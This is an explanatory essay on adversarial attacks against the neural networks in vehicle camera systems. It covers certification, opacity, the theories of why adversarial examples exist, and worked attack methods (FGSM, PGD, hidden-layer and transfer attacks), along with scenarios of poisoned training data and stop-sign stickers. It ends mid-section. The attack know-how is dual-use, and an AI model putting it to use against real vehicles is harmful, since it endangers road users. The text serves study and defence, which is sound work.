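# Attacks on the hidden layers of neural networks, and why vehicle vision systems are hard to certify

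## What does a hidden layer compute, and what would it mean to certify a network?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the pixel values of a camera image, into an output, such as the label "stop sign". It does this in stages, and the stages between input and output are called hidden layers. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the numbers that govern them. Carmakers use such networks to find signs, pedestrians and other vehicles in camera images. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, 2021), a report for the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), argues that such systems follow implicit rules drawn from statistics over large collections of data, and that attackers can exploit the resulting complexity.

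One obvious response to these attacks is to certify the networks before they are used on the road. "Certify" can mean that a mathematician proves something about a network's outputs, or that a public authority permits a vehicle to be sold. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of how a network turns pixels into a label.

### The arithmetic

In a feedforward network, numbers move in one direction only, from input to output. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons, and every unit performs the same two steps, which Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, set out formally. The unit multiplies each number from the preceding layer by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. It then applies an activation function to the sum. A very common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit,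 which passes a positive number on and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the unit's activation. For a whole layer at once, with W for the table of weights and b for the biases:

new activations = ReLU(W × old activations + b)

The output layer usually leaves out the ReLU.

A network small enough to compute by hand has two inputs, x1 and x2 (the brightness of two pixels, say), one hidden layer with two units, and one output:

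h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 − h2

Its answer is "stop sign" when y exceeds 0.75. It has six weights, all of them 1 or −1, and its biases are zero. For the input (1, 1), the first hidden unit computes 1 + 1 = 2, which ReLU leaves alone. The second computes 1 − 1 = 0. So y = 2 − 0 = 2, and the answer is "stop sign". Engineers call this calculation a forward pass. Here it is again with two other inputs beside it:

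| Input (x1, x2) | x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | h1 | h2 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | stop sign |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no stop sign |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | stop sign |

ReLU changes the output in the last row. Without it, y would equal (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2 for every input, and the hidden layer would be redundant, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. With ReLU, the formula depends on which units are above zero. When neither input is negative, y = 2·x2 if x1 ≥ x2 and y = x1 + x2 otherwise, which is equivalent to y = x2 + min(x1, x2).

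Vision networks do the same thing on a far larger scale; *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) mentions hundreds of millions of weights. Most are convolutional, meaning they apply small sets of weights as filters to one patch of the image after another. Each filter responds to an edge, a shape or a dark area.

An algorithm sets those weights. Engineers collect images, label them, and choose a loss function, a formula for how wrong an answer is. The algorithm then works out in which direction a small change to each weight would lower the loss, adjusts the weights accordingly, and repeats this many times. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first course on machine learning often have to program this procedure themselves. The procedure is well understood, but the network it produces is hard to understand.

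### What "unpredictable" can mean

A trained neural network is a deterministic mathematical function, although people often call networks unpredictable and may mean that their output is random. Training involves chance, but the weights are fixed afterwards, so the input (1, 1) gives y = 2 every time. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) grants that networks are fully transparent in this sense.

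They may also mean that the answer is sensitive to small changes. With x1 = 1, the small network gives y = 0.74 at x2 = 0.37 and y = 0.76 at x2 = 0.38, so a step of 0.01 in x2 changes the answer to "stop sign". Every classifier has a boundary like this somewhere. It is dangerous when it lies close to ordinary images, because an attacker can then look for an adversarial example, an input changed on purpose to make the network answer wrongly.

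The remaining possibility is that nobody has a description of the network short enough to use for predicting its answers on new inputs. Opacity here means the lack of a short, checkable account of what the hidden layers do, even though anyone who holds the file can read every number in them. The six-weight network is not opaque, because the rule "stop sign whenever x2 + min(x1, x2) exceeds 0.75" gives its answer for every non-negative input without running it. For a network with a hundred million weights, the full list of weights also determines every answer, but one has to run the network to find out what the answer is. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) makes the same distinction, saying that an algorithm ought to be a succinct and intelligible description of the programs that carry it out, and that a complete list of a network's matrices does not qualify.

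The idea that a process can be calculable but not foreseeable is an older one. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) discusses the physicist Stephen Wolfram's conjecture that most systems have no shortcut to their later states, so anyone who wants to know step n has to work through all n steps. The parallel with networks is loose, because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers and quickly gives the answer for one image. But a safety engineer still has no statement about how the network will handle images that nobody has run yet.

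Such a statement might exist for a large network and merely be hard to find. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives a partial answer. Rao measures the complexity of a function by the length of the shortest program that computes it, and proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. This follows almost directly from the definition, because a short program that agreed with the network everywhere would compute the same function, so the function would not have been complex. The theorem therefore holds for any network, including the six-weight one, and by itself it doesn't show whether the disagreements are many or whether they matter on a road. A large file of weights doesn't prove high complexity either, since a huge network may compute something simple, and no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The case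 for calling vehicle networks opaque therefore rests on experience with trying to interpret them, not on a theorem. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to hold in a limited region of inputs.

### Tracing a requirement

In conventional software, the short description exists because engineers write it before the code. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes how a team refines a high-level requirement into low-level requirements that are concrete enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. A trace then links the code to its requirement, and is often just a comment above a function giving the requirement's number. Traces help engineers find code that has no requirement, which may introduce unwanted behaviour, and requirements that have no code, which is a sign that somebody forgot to implement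 them.

A trained network breaks the chain from requirements to code. Training changes values in memory but not the hand-written code, so there are no new lines to annotate. There are also no low-level requirements for the hidden units. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that engineers turn to neural networks exactly where they have failed to break a task such as "recognise a pedestrian" into steps precise enough to program. Some hidden units do respond to recognisable things such as edges, but an edge filter is as useful for shadows as for pedestrians, so finding one does not connect it to the requirement to recognise pedestrians.

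Aravantinos and Diehl suggest tracing requirements instead to the training images, the layout of the layers and the training settings. Engineers would split "urban traffic" into one-way streets, roundabouts and so on, and assign each image to one of these parts. This seems worth doing because it gives a reason for including each image, but it does not show which weights handle roundabouts or whether they do so well. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that engineers can therefore show that single examples of a requirement pass, but not that the requirement holds in general.

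### Testing, certificate, approval

Testing means running the network on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. It works on networks of any practical size, and it finds real errors. But even if the small network outputs "stop sign" for each of a thousand test points near (1, 1), it could still output something else for an untested point nearby.

If x1 and x2 both lie between 0.9 and 1.1, then x2 and the smaller of the two are each at least 0.9, so y is at least 1.8. The network therefore answers "stop sign" at every one of the infinitely many points in that square. This result is a certificate, a mathematical guarantee about a network's output over a stated set of inputs. A certificate requires a specification, which is a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. The guarantee covers only the label, so it would still be valid if the two pixels came from a red balloon.

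For larger networks, a program called a verifier has to look for the proof. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the task as a search for an input in the set for which the layer-by-layer equations hold and the output violates the specification. Any such input is a counterexample, and if none exists, the specification holds throughout the set. Because the verifier may have bugs, *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) has it export the proof as inequalities between exact fractions, which a separate program can check with plain arithmetic. Where a proof is too hard to get, Huang and colleagues allow for statistical guarantees with a stated margin of error.

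An approval, by contrast, is an authority's permission to sell or operate a vehicle. Confusingly, Huang and colleagues call the approval process "certification". In their account, the manufacturer must show a body such as Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency that the product meets a set of high-level requirements, and may use both proofs and tests as evidence.

According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), the verifier Reluplex proved ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. European and American aviation regulators have issued initial guidance on what applicants with AI-based systems will have to show, and the European guidance includes objectives for how developers train and verify their models. Proofs like Reluplex's may help an applicant, but they do not amount to regulatory approval.

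The JRC's *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022) describes testing under the United Nations vehicle rules of the time as black-box testing, which covers specific functions, such as emergency braking and lane keeping, without examining the AI components behind them. An authority could therefore approve a car whose neural networks had no certificate of any kind.

### The network in the car, and who might attack it

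Dede and colleagues divide the driving software into perception, planning and control. Perception turns sensor data into objects, lanes and positions, planning chooses a path, and control operates the steering, accelerator and brakes. In 2021 they found machine learning mostly in perception, though some researchers were already training single networks to turn pixels directly into steering commands. A mistake in an early stage carries into the later ones. If perception misreads a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the planner may compute a smooth path that obeys the speed limit but enters the junction without stopping.

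An attacker's options depend partly on what they know about the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can calculate how each hidden unit will respond to any change in the input. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the weights and can at best submit inputs and observe the outputs. The American standards institute, NIST (2025), defines white-box attacks more strictly, requiring that the attacker also know the training data, and calls attacks with partial knowledge "gray-box". It considers black-box attacks the most practical and white-box attacks mainly a test against the worst case.

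Carmakers publish little about their networks, but this secrecy protects the networks less than one might expect. A deceptive input made for one network often works on others with different designs, so an attacker can build a substitute network, use full access to it to find a deceptive input, and then try that input on the real target.

Dede and colleagues also use several hypothetical scenarios to examine what an attacker can access. Someone with paint or stickers can alter a road sign, which affects only the cars that pass it. Someone who breaks into the car's internal network, over the internet or during maintenance, can tamper with the data passing from perception to planning.

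A more patient attacker could target the training data. In one scenario, the attacker puts up signs shaped like stop signs that read "SHOP". Cars stop and report an anomaly, a human operator marks the pattern as one to ignore, and the manufacturer sends the correction to the whole fleet. After that, a sticker that turns the T on a real stop sign into an H is enough to make cars ignore the sign. An employee or intruder who controls the manufacturer's update server could directly replace the network in every car at once. When Dede and colleagues wrote, attacks on the AI components of vehicles were still confined to theoretical analysis and controlled experiments.

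## Does opacity itself make a network open to attack?

The argument that opacity makes a network open to attack has four premises:

1. A training algorithm sets the network's behaviour, and nobody specifies that behaviour in advance.
2. No hidden unit has a meaning that an engineer assigned to it.
3. Engineers therefore cannot list, by inspecting the network, the regions of inputs where it answers wrongly.
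4. An attacker needs only one such region, while a defender has to rule out all of them.

People who rely on this argument rarely spell it out. Dede and colleagues, for instance, warn that attackers can exploit "the high complexity of AI systems to their own advantage". In its 2022 brief, the JRC says these systems are opaque because nobody defines their logic explicitly. It adds that even experts struggle to see why a system made a given decision, which makes it harder to audit a vehicle before deployment and to settle liability after a crash. It also notes, however, that black-box attacks can fool a vehicle's sign recognition.

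In a more recent risk analysis, *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner treated opacity and weakness to attack as separate problems. They rated five limitations of the networks that interpret a vehicle's camera images, including lack of robustness and lack of explainability. For lack of robustness, they rated the risk from attackers "high" in all three of their scenarios: a crafted object in the scene, manipulated training images, and a sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road. For lack of explainability, they considered an attacker who causes misclassifications that go unnoticed because nobody can trace the network's decisions, and rated the risk "medium". They judged that lack of explainability limits safety validation and helps stealthy attacks but is not directly hazardous. All these ratings rest on their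 own judgement, without incident data.

In training, nobody specifies the network's behaviour or gives the hidden units a meaning, and nobody can list the faulty regions by reading the weights. But a defender can search for those regions by computer, or try to prove that a given set of inputs contains none, and neither method depends on knowing what a hidden unit means.

The attacker's advantage over the defender is mostly a matter of logic. The attacker needs to find only one image within the budget that fools the network, while the defender has to show that there are none, which even a million failed attacks would not prove. In practice the advantage is somewhat smaller, because the attacker also has to get the image in front of the camera, and the defender can ignore regions where the network fails if no attacker could reach them.

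However, the argument assumes that faulty regions exist. It may show that opacity keeps a defender from finding or excluding them, but it gives no reason to think that opacity causes them. Whether it does depends on why adversarial examples exist, and researchers have proposed several explanations.

### Many small effects

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are easy to fool because they are too close to linear, and that plain linear models have the same weakness. Early researchers had suspected that the cause was how nonlinear the networks were.

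A linear classifier has no hidden layers. It computes a single weighted sum of the pixels and gives one answer if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, the perturbation budget. The most damaging choice is to raise every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lower every pixel that has a negative weight by ε, or the reverse. All the changes then push the total in the same direction:

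change in total = ε × (average size of a weight) × (number of pixels)

If each pixel can change by at most ε = 0.01 and the weights average 0.1 in size, an attacker can shift the weighted sum by 0.1 in an image of 100 pixels and by 100 in an image of 100,000 pixels. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its positive and negative contributions largely cancel out.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images. When they changed each pixel by a quarter of the range between "no ink" and "ink", it misclassified 99%, although people can still read such digits easily.

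This is about as transparent as an image classifier gets. One can print the weights as a picture, and the formula gives the worst possible perturbation exactly. It also certifies that the answer for an image cannot change if the total is further from zero than ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. At that budget, 99% of the test images have no certificate of the right answer, so the model is weak even though its defender knows everything about it.

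In the same paper, a multi-class linear model misclassified 99.9% of its adversarial digits, and a network with hidden layers misclassified 89.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues then generated adversarial examples during training and taught the network with hidden layers to label them correctly. This method, called adversarial training, reduced its error to 17.9%. When they trained on random noise instead, the error stayed at 86.2% or above. They argue that a linear model cannot benefit from adversarial training in this way, because it cannot keep its output constant around each training image and still give different images different answers. A network needs at least one hidden layer to do both, so the layers that make it opaque also make this defence possible.

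Later evidence has challenged the linear explanation. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) cites experiments in which linear classifiers do not always suffer from adversarial examples. This is consistent with *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), which says small perturbations can fool a linear classifier when its weighted sum for an image is much smaller than the length of the weight vector. A linear model that separates its classes by a wide margin can therefore resist such perturbations.

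*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) raises a more serious objection to the linear explanation. A ReLU network is linear only in pieces, because its formula depends on which hidden units are above zero. If the linear explanation applied exactly, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same piece. Measurements along the line between them showed that they do not, and that the network changes pieces more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The network is therefore not exactly linear around an image, but neighbouring pieces may have similar slopes, so small effects could still add up across them. The objection also does not affect the result for logistic regression, which is linear everywhere.

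### Fragile features in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the training data. Networks usually learn only to maximise accuracy, so they use any pattern that helps predict the label, including ones people cannot see.

Ilyas and colleagues call any function that turns an image into a number a feature. For example, a feature could measure how furry the image looks. Suppose images belong to two classes, labeled y = 1 and y = −1, and f(x) is a feature's value on image x. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, meaning that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. Fragile features, which they call "non-robust", are useful but don't meet this second condition.

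To show that networks rely on them, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. For example, they took a photograph of a dog, calculated a small perturbation that made an ordinary network classify it as a cat, and stored the perturbed photograph under the label "cat". A new network trained only on such images classified unmodified test photographs well. If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the old network, the new one would have learned nothing about real cats from them.

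They also ran the reverse experiment, trying to remove the fragile features. For each training image, they recorded the activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They then adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until its activations matched, and gave the result the original image's label. This was meant to keep only the features that the robust network used. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way had some resistance to attacks. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network, the new network was accurate on clean images but had almost no resistance.

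This second result is weaker than it first looked. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. Adversarial training gave 61.6% accuracy under attack, and ordinary training on the filtered images gave 2.0%. They found that the filtered images still contain fragile features.

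If fragile features are what make a network vulnerable, opacity is not the cause, since a fully transparent model that used the same patterns would be just as easy to fool. But the same features can also make a network opaque, because people find it hard to explain a network that relies on patterns they cannot see. Opacity and vulnerability would then occur together without either causing the other.

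Ilyas and colleagues say there may be other causes, and Crawford and colleagues measured one of them. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether an adversarial image that fooled the original also shifted the copies' answers. If it did, the attack had probably changed features that all the copies had learned from the data. If it did not, they called the attack an adversarial bug, meaning that it exploited a flaw specific to one set of weights. With small budgets, a sizeable share of successful attacks on ordinary networks were bugs, but with larger budgets, most attacks used fragile features.

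Bugs were also easily disrupted. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured adversarial images. Ordinary adversarial images kept their false label about 95% of the time, while those they had designed not to fool the copies returned to their correct label about 86% of the time.

Of the weaknesses researchers have described, these bugs come closest to the "faulty regions" in the argument from opacity, because nobody could foresee them from the training data alone. But they cannot explain every successful attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier combined twelve networks to test whether their quirks would average out, and a large perturbation aimed at just one network still made the combination wrong 87.9% of the time. Crawford and colleagues also caution that bugs and fragile features probably lie on a continuous scale, and that their method assumes separately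 trained copies learn much the same features.

### More features than hidden units

The remaining explanation concerns the hidden layers directly. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues studied how a network can store more features than it has hidden units, which they called superposition. The network represents each feature as a direction, a particular pattern of activations across many units. With more directions than units, they cannot all be at right angles to each other, so activating one feature slightly activates others as well. In the notation of Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, the network reads off feature j as

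reading of feature j = own activation + sum over other features of (their activation × their overlap with j)

The sum is usually harmless because few features are active in any one image. But suppose the "stop sign" direction overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features. An attacker who raises each of the 50 by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the "stop sign" reading, although nothing in the image looks more like a stop sign.

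Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The researchers controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often features appeared, since such a network represents more features when each is rarely present. Across 30 models, vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Making the networks more robust through adversarial training also reduced superposition.

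Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence for ResNet18, a full-size image network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features. It rebuilt the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. Adversarial images also activated more features than clean images, about 351 compared with 126 in the last stage. But Gorton and Lewis could not change the superposition in ResNet18 itself, so they could not show that it caused the network's vulnerability.

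Stevinson and colleagues came closer to showing this. They first designed an artificial task in which the input contains evidence for several classes and the right answer is the class with the most evidence, so the right answer is known even after a perturbation. Attacks succeeded when the network had fewer hidden units than classes, but when it had as many hidden units as classes, 1,000 attempts failed at every budget they tried.

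They then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the output. In a network with ten classes and two units in that layer, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes it was not aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, the correlation dropped to 0.16. The two-unit network classified only 59% of clean images correctly, so the clearest result comes from a network too inaccurate to use in a car. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can also be vulnerable without it.

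Superposition and fragile features may be connected. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave the same kind of toy network 30 robust features and 70 fragile ones, which were thirty times weaker. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 fragile features at every setting he tried, and with fewer features to store, it had less superposition. An ordinarily trained network kept all 100 at two of the four settings. The result was partly built into the design, because each fragile feature adds only about 1/900 as much to the squared error as a robust one, so a network loses little by dropping it. His networks also only reconstructed their inputs rather than classifying them.

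This explanation links opacity and vulnerability most closely, because a hidden unit that serves several unrelated features is hard to label. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that researchers have proposed superposition as an explanation for both. Superposition would also fit Goodfellow and colleagues' finding that the weights of their adversarially trained network were easier to interpret. Still, unreadable units are not enough to infer that a network is vulnerable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that units with mixed meanings can appear even when a network has enough units for all its features.

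### Does opacity cause the weakness?

Opacity does not literally make a network open to attack. Writing a short description of a network would not change its weights, so every image that fooled it before would still fool it. The logistic regression on 3s and 7s is easy to attack even though nothing in it is hidden, and researchers who attacked stereo cameras in 2026 also fooled algorithms that contain no neural network.

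It is more plausible that some of the properties that make a network hard to describe also make it easy to fool. Two candidates are superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units, and patterns that people cannot see. The toy experiments support this link well. The evidence for full-size vision networks is thinner, because Gorton and Lewis relied on an indirect measure and Stevinson and colleagues mainly studied the step from the last hidden layer to the output. Stevinson's group expects the mechanism to vary with the attack and the network, and suspects that superposition matters most when a network has little spare capacity.

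### Does opacity stop the defender?

An attacker with the weights doesn't need to understand the network, because they can use its gradient. The gradient indicates for each pixel whether a slightly higher or lower value would make the answer worse, and a computer can calculate it with the same method that training uses. Stevinson and colleagues showed on an artificial task how little understanding would add. They worked out the best possible attack from full knowledge of the feature directions and compared it with a standard gradient attack made without that knowledge. The two attacks pointed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 means identical and random directions score about 0.

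A defender can run the same attack, so opacity does not prevent anyone from finding weak spots one at a time. Adversarial training relies on this search, but the search gives a skewed sample. Crawford and colleagues found that gradient attacks favour fragile features once the perturbation budget is large enough, so a defender who tests only with large budgets may see few of the bugs that smaller perturbations would expose.

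Ruling out weak spots is harder because it requires proving something about every input in a set. One line of arithmetic is enough for logistic regression, but no such one-line proof exists for a deep network. Opacity doesn't explain all of this difficulty, since a verifier works through the arithmetic without knowing what any unit means. Its main obstacle is the amount of arithmetic. Whether understanding the network better would shorten the proof is a separate question.

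Opacity does more harm before and after the proof than during it. A verifier checks only the inputs engineers specify, and engineers who don't know which patterns a network relies on may omit the inputs an attacker will use. After an attack, they may also not know which pattern caused the error or whether a repair has removed it. This seems to be the strongest form of the argument from opacity, but it is based on reasoning and on expert judgements like those of Pavlitska and colleagues. None of the experiments on linearity, fragile features or superposition compared defenders who understood a network with defenders who did not.

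## How does a small change to the input take over the hidden layers?

An attacker who has the weights can calculate the gradient by working backwards through the hidden layers, from the output to the pixels. The attacker can then use the gradient to shift every pixel value in the harmful direction at once.

### One step against the gradient

For the input (1, 1), the six-weight network gives y = 2 and the answer "stop sign". Since y = h1 − h2, y rises by 1 when h1 rises by 1 and falls by 1 when h2 rises by 1. The first hidden unit is above zero, so a small rise in either x1 or x2 raises h1 by the same amount. The second is exactly zero, and software usually treats such a unit as switched off, so h2 drops out of the calculation. The gradient of y, meaning its sensitivity to each input, is therefore (1, 1).

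To make the stop sign disappear, the attacker moves both inputs against the gradient. With a budget of 0.75 per input:

(1, 1) − 0.75 × (1, 1) = (0.25, 0.25)

Now h1 is 0.5 instead of 2, h2 is still zero, and y has fallen to 0.5. That is below the threshold of 0.75, so the answer changes to "no stop sign". No other change within this budget lowers y further, and a budget below 0.625 would have been too small to change the answer.

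This attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived by treating the network as linear around the image. Its general form raises the loss:

adversarial input = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x)

The sign function keeps only the direction of each sensitivity, so a pixel with little influence moves as far as one with a lot. The attack takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to change how GoogLeNet, a Google image network, labelled a photograph, with a step no larger than the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. A much larger step of 0.1 made a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, misclassify 87.15% of the test images. It gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

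### Many small steps

A single step can miss, because the gradient changes whenever a hidden unit switches on or off along the way. Suppose the small network receives (0.3, 0.2), and the attacker wants it to report a stop sign that isn't there, with a budget of 0.2 per input. At this point both hidden units are on and the effects of x1 cancel out, so the gradient is (0, 2). FGSM raises only x2, and y ends up at 0.7, just short of the threshold. But once x2 is larger than x1, the second hidden unit switches off and x1 starts to matter. An attacker who takes a smaller step of 0.15 and then recalculates the gradient finds this out:

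| | x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | no stop sign |
| FGSM, one step of 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | no stop sign |
| First step of 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 | no stop sign |
| Second step of 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.80 | stop sign |

The second small step would have taken x2 to 0.50, which is outside the budget, so the attacker cut it back to 0.40. This correction is called projection, and the whole procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

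next x = Π(current x + α × sign(gradient of the loss at current x))

where α is the step size and Π moves any input that has left the budget back to the nearest permitted value. They also restart the attack from many random points within the budget, in case one starting point leads nowhere.

Repeating the attack step fools real networks much more often. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked ResNet-50, a widely used image network, changing each colour value by at most 16/255. One FGSM step fooled it on 49.2% of images, and ten smaller steps fooled it on 99.6%.

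### Growth from layer to layer

A perturbation can grow or shrink at every layer. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives an upper limit for a ReLU network:

size of the change after a layer ≤ largest stretch of its weights × size of the change before it

Size here means ordinary geometric length, and a layer's largest stretch is the largest factor by which its weights can lengthen any vector. In the small network, the first layer's largest stretch is √2, or about 1.41. The attack from (1, 1) to (0.25, 0.25) moves the input by about 1.06 and the hidden activations by 1.5, which is the most this layer allows for a change of that size. Moving the input the same distance from (1, 1) to (0.25, 1.75) leaves the hidden activations at 2 and 0. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the change as well as its size, and an attacker uses the gradient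 to choose the direction. In a deep network the layers' limits multiply, so ten layers that can each double a change could together enlarge it 1,024 times.

Those are limits, and actual growth is usually smaller. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured it in four ResNet and VGG image networks on three image collections. They ran each image through the network with and without a change, calculated the average squared difference in activations at every stage, and divided each stage's figure by the one before. To find the normal range, they measured growth after harmless changes (random crops, mirror images and random noise) and set the upper bound at the mean plus three standard deviations. Growth exceeded this bound at one or more stages for 87.51% of attacked images and 3.57% of harmlessly altered ones.

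The growth was also concentrated, with the largest of these ratios making up 70% of their sum on average. On CIFAR-10, the largest ratio was most often at the final step, from the last hidden layer to the output. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it was late in the ResNets but at the very first stage in the VGGs. *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis (LSA) framework* (2022) found that PGD disturbed hidden layers far more than FGSM did, and that the most disturbed layer likewise depended on the network's design. An engineer therefore can't protect only one particular layer.

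The baseline calls for some caution because a mirror image changes most pixels a great deal from the start, which leaves less room for growth. Abnormal growth is also not a reliable sign of an attack. Almost every PGD image exceeded the bound, but about a fifth of the images from AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks, stayed within it at every stage.

### Aiming at the hidden activations

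FGSM and PGD aim at the output and disturb the hidden layers on the way. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, instead chose a hidden layer and made one image imitate another there. The attacker starts with a source image and picks a guide image, which can show anything. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) sets out the task as an optimisation problem:

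find the image x′ that minimises ‖activations(x′) − activations(guide)‖²
while no pixel of x′ differs from the source by more than δ

In the small network, suppose the source is (1, 1) and the guide is (1, 0), which is not a stop sign. Their hidden activations are (2, 0) and (1, 1). With a budget of 0.75, the closest imitation of the guide is (1, 0.25), whose activations of (1.25, 0.75) lie three quarters of the way from the source's to the guide's. The output y is now 0.5, so the network no longer detects the stop sign, although the attacker never used a label or looked at the output.

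Sabour and colleagues found that changes too small to notice could make a network's internal representation of one natural image resemble that of another, the guide image. Such an attack can be hard to catch by monitoring the network from inside, because the layers after the attacked one receive only its output. If the two representations are close, a monitor placed after the attacked layer gets nearly the same numbers as it would for the guide image.

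### Networks the attacker cannot open

All of these attacks need the network's weights. An attacker without them can compute the perturbation on a substitute network, but plain PGD transfers poorly. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a ten-step attack fooled ResNet-50 almost every time but fooled a vision transformer, which has a very different design, on only 7.5% of images. The repeated steps had fitted the perturbation too closely to ResNet-50's weights.

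Attacks on intermediate features are designed to avoid this overfitting. In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019) pushed an image's activations at a chosen layer towards those of a target, much as Sabour's attack does. More recent versions are designed to disturb the features that matter to many networks. The Blackbox Feature-driven Attack (BFA) weights each hidden feature by its importance to suppress features peculiar to the substitute. The Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA) changes the important features first and then searches for pixels that produce them.

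Wang and colleagues compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under one set of rules, with 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255. For most of them, ResNet-50 was the substitute. The victims were eight ordinary networks, including ResNet-50 itself, and five defences. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | Vision transformer | Adversarially trained network | Average of all 13 |
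|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 11.9 | 40.0 | 30.3 |
| Ten-step FGSM | 99.6 | 7.5 | 39.7 | 27.7 |
| P2FA | 100.0 | 43.7 | 43.9 | 69.3 |
| BFA | 98.4 | 52.7 | 44.6 | 71.6 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 90.6 | 60.9 | 91.2 |

OPS, the strongest of these attacks, applies many random transformations to the image and small random changes to the input, then combines the resulting gradients so that the perturbation depends less on any one version of the image. It does not target hidden features. Weak attacks all reach about 40% on the adversarially trained network, which suggests that it would get many of those images wrong without any attack.

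Before this comparison, researchers often tested new attacks against weak competitors. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025), for example, reported that its attack, dSVA, transferred better than those it was compared with. Under Wang and colleagues' rules, dSVA averaged 58.5%, while an older attack of the same general type averaged 75.1%.

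These rates count any wrong answer as a success. Making the network mistake a stop sign for one particular other sign is much harder. L2T, which learns which image transformations to combine, produced the label the attacker wanted in 56.6% of cases on average, but in only 0.2% on the adversarially trained network. OPS was an exception and reached 45.2% on that network. These results are for image files that the attacker can edit pixel by pixel. Printed signs and road markings add further difficulties.

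### Training against the attack

Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues expressed the method as two nested problems:

choose the weights that minimise the average, over the training data, of
the largest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause

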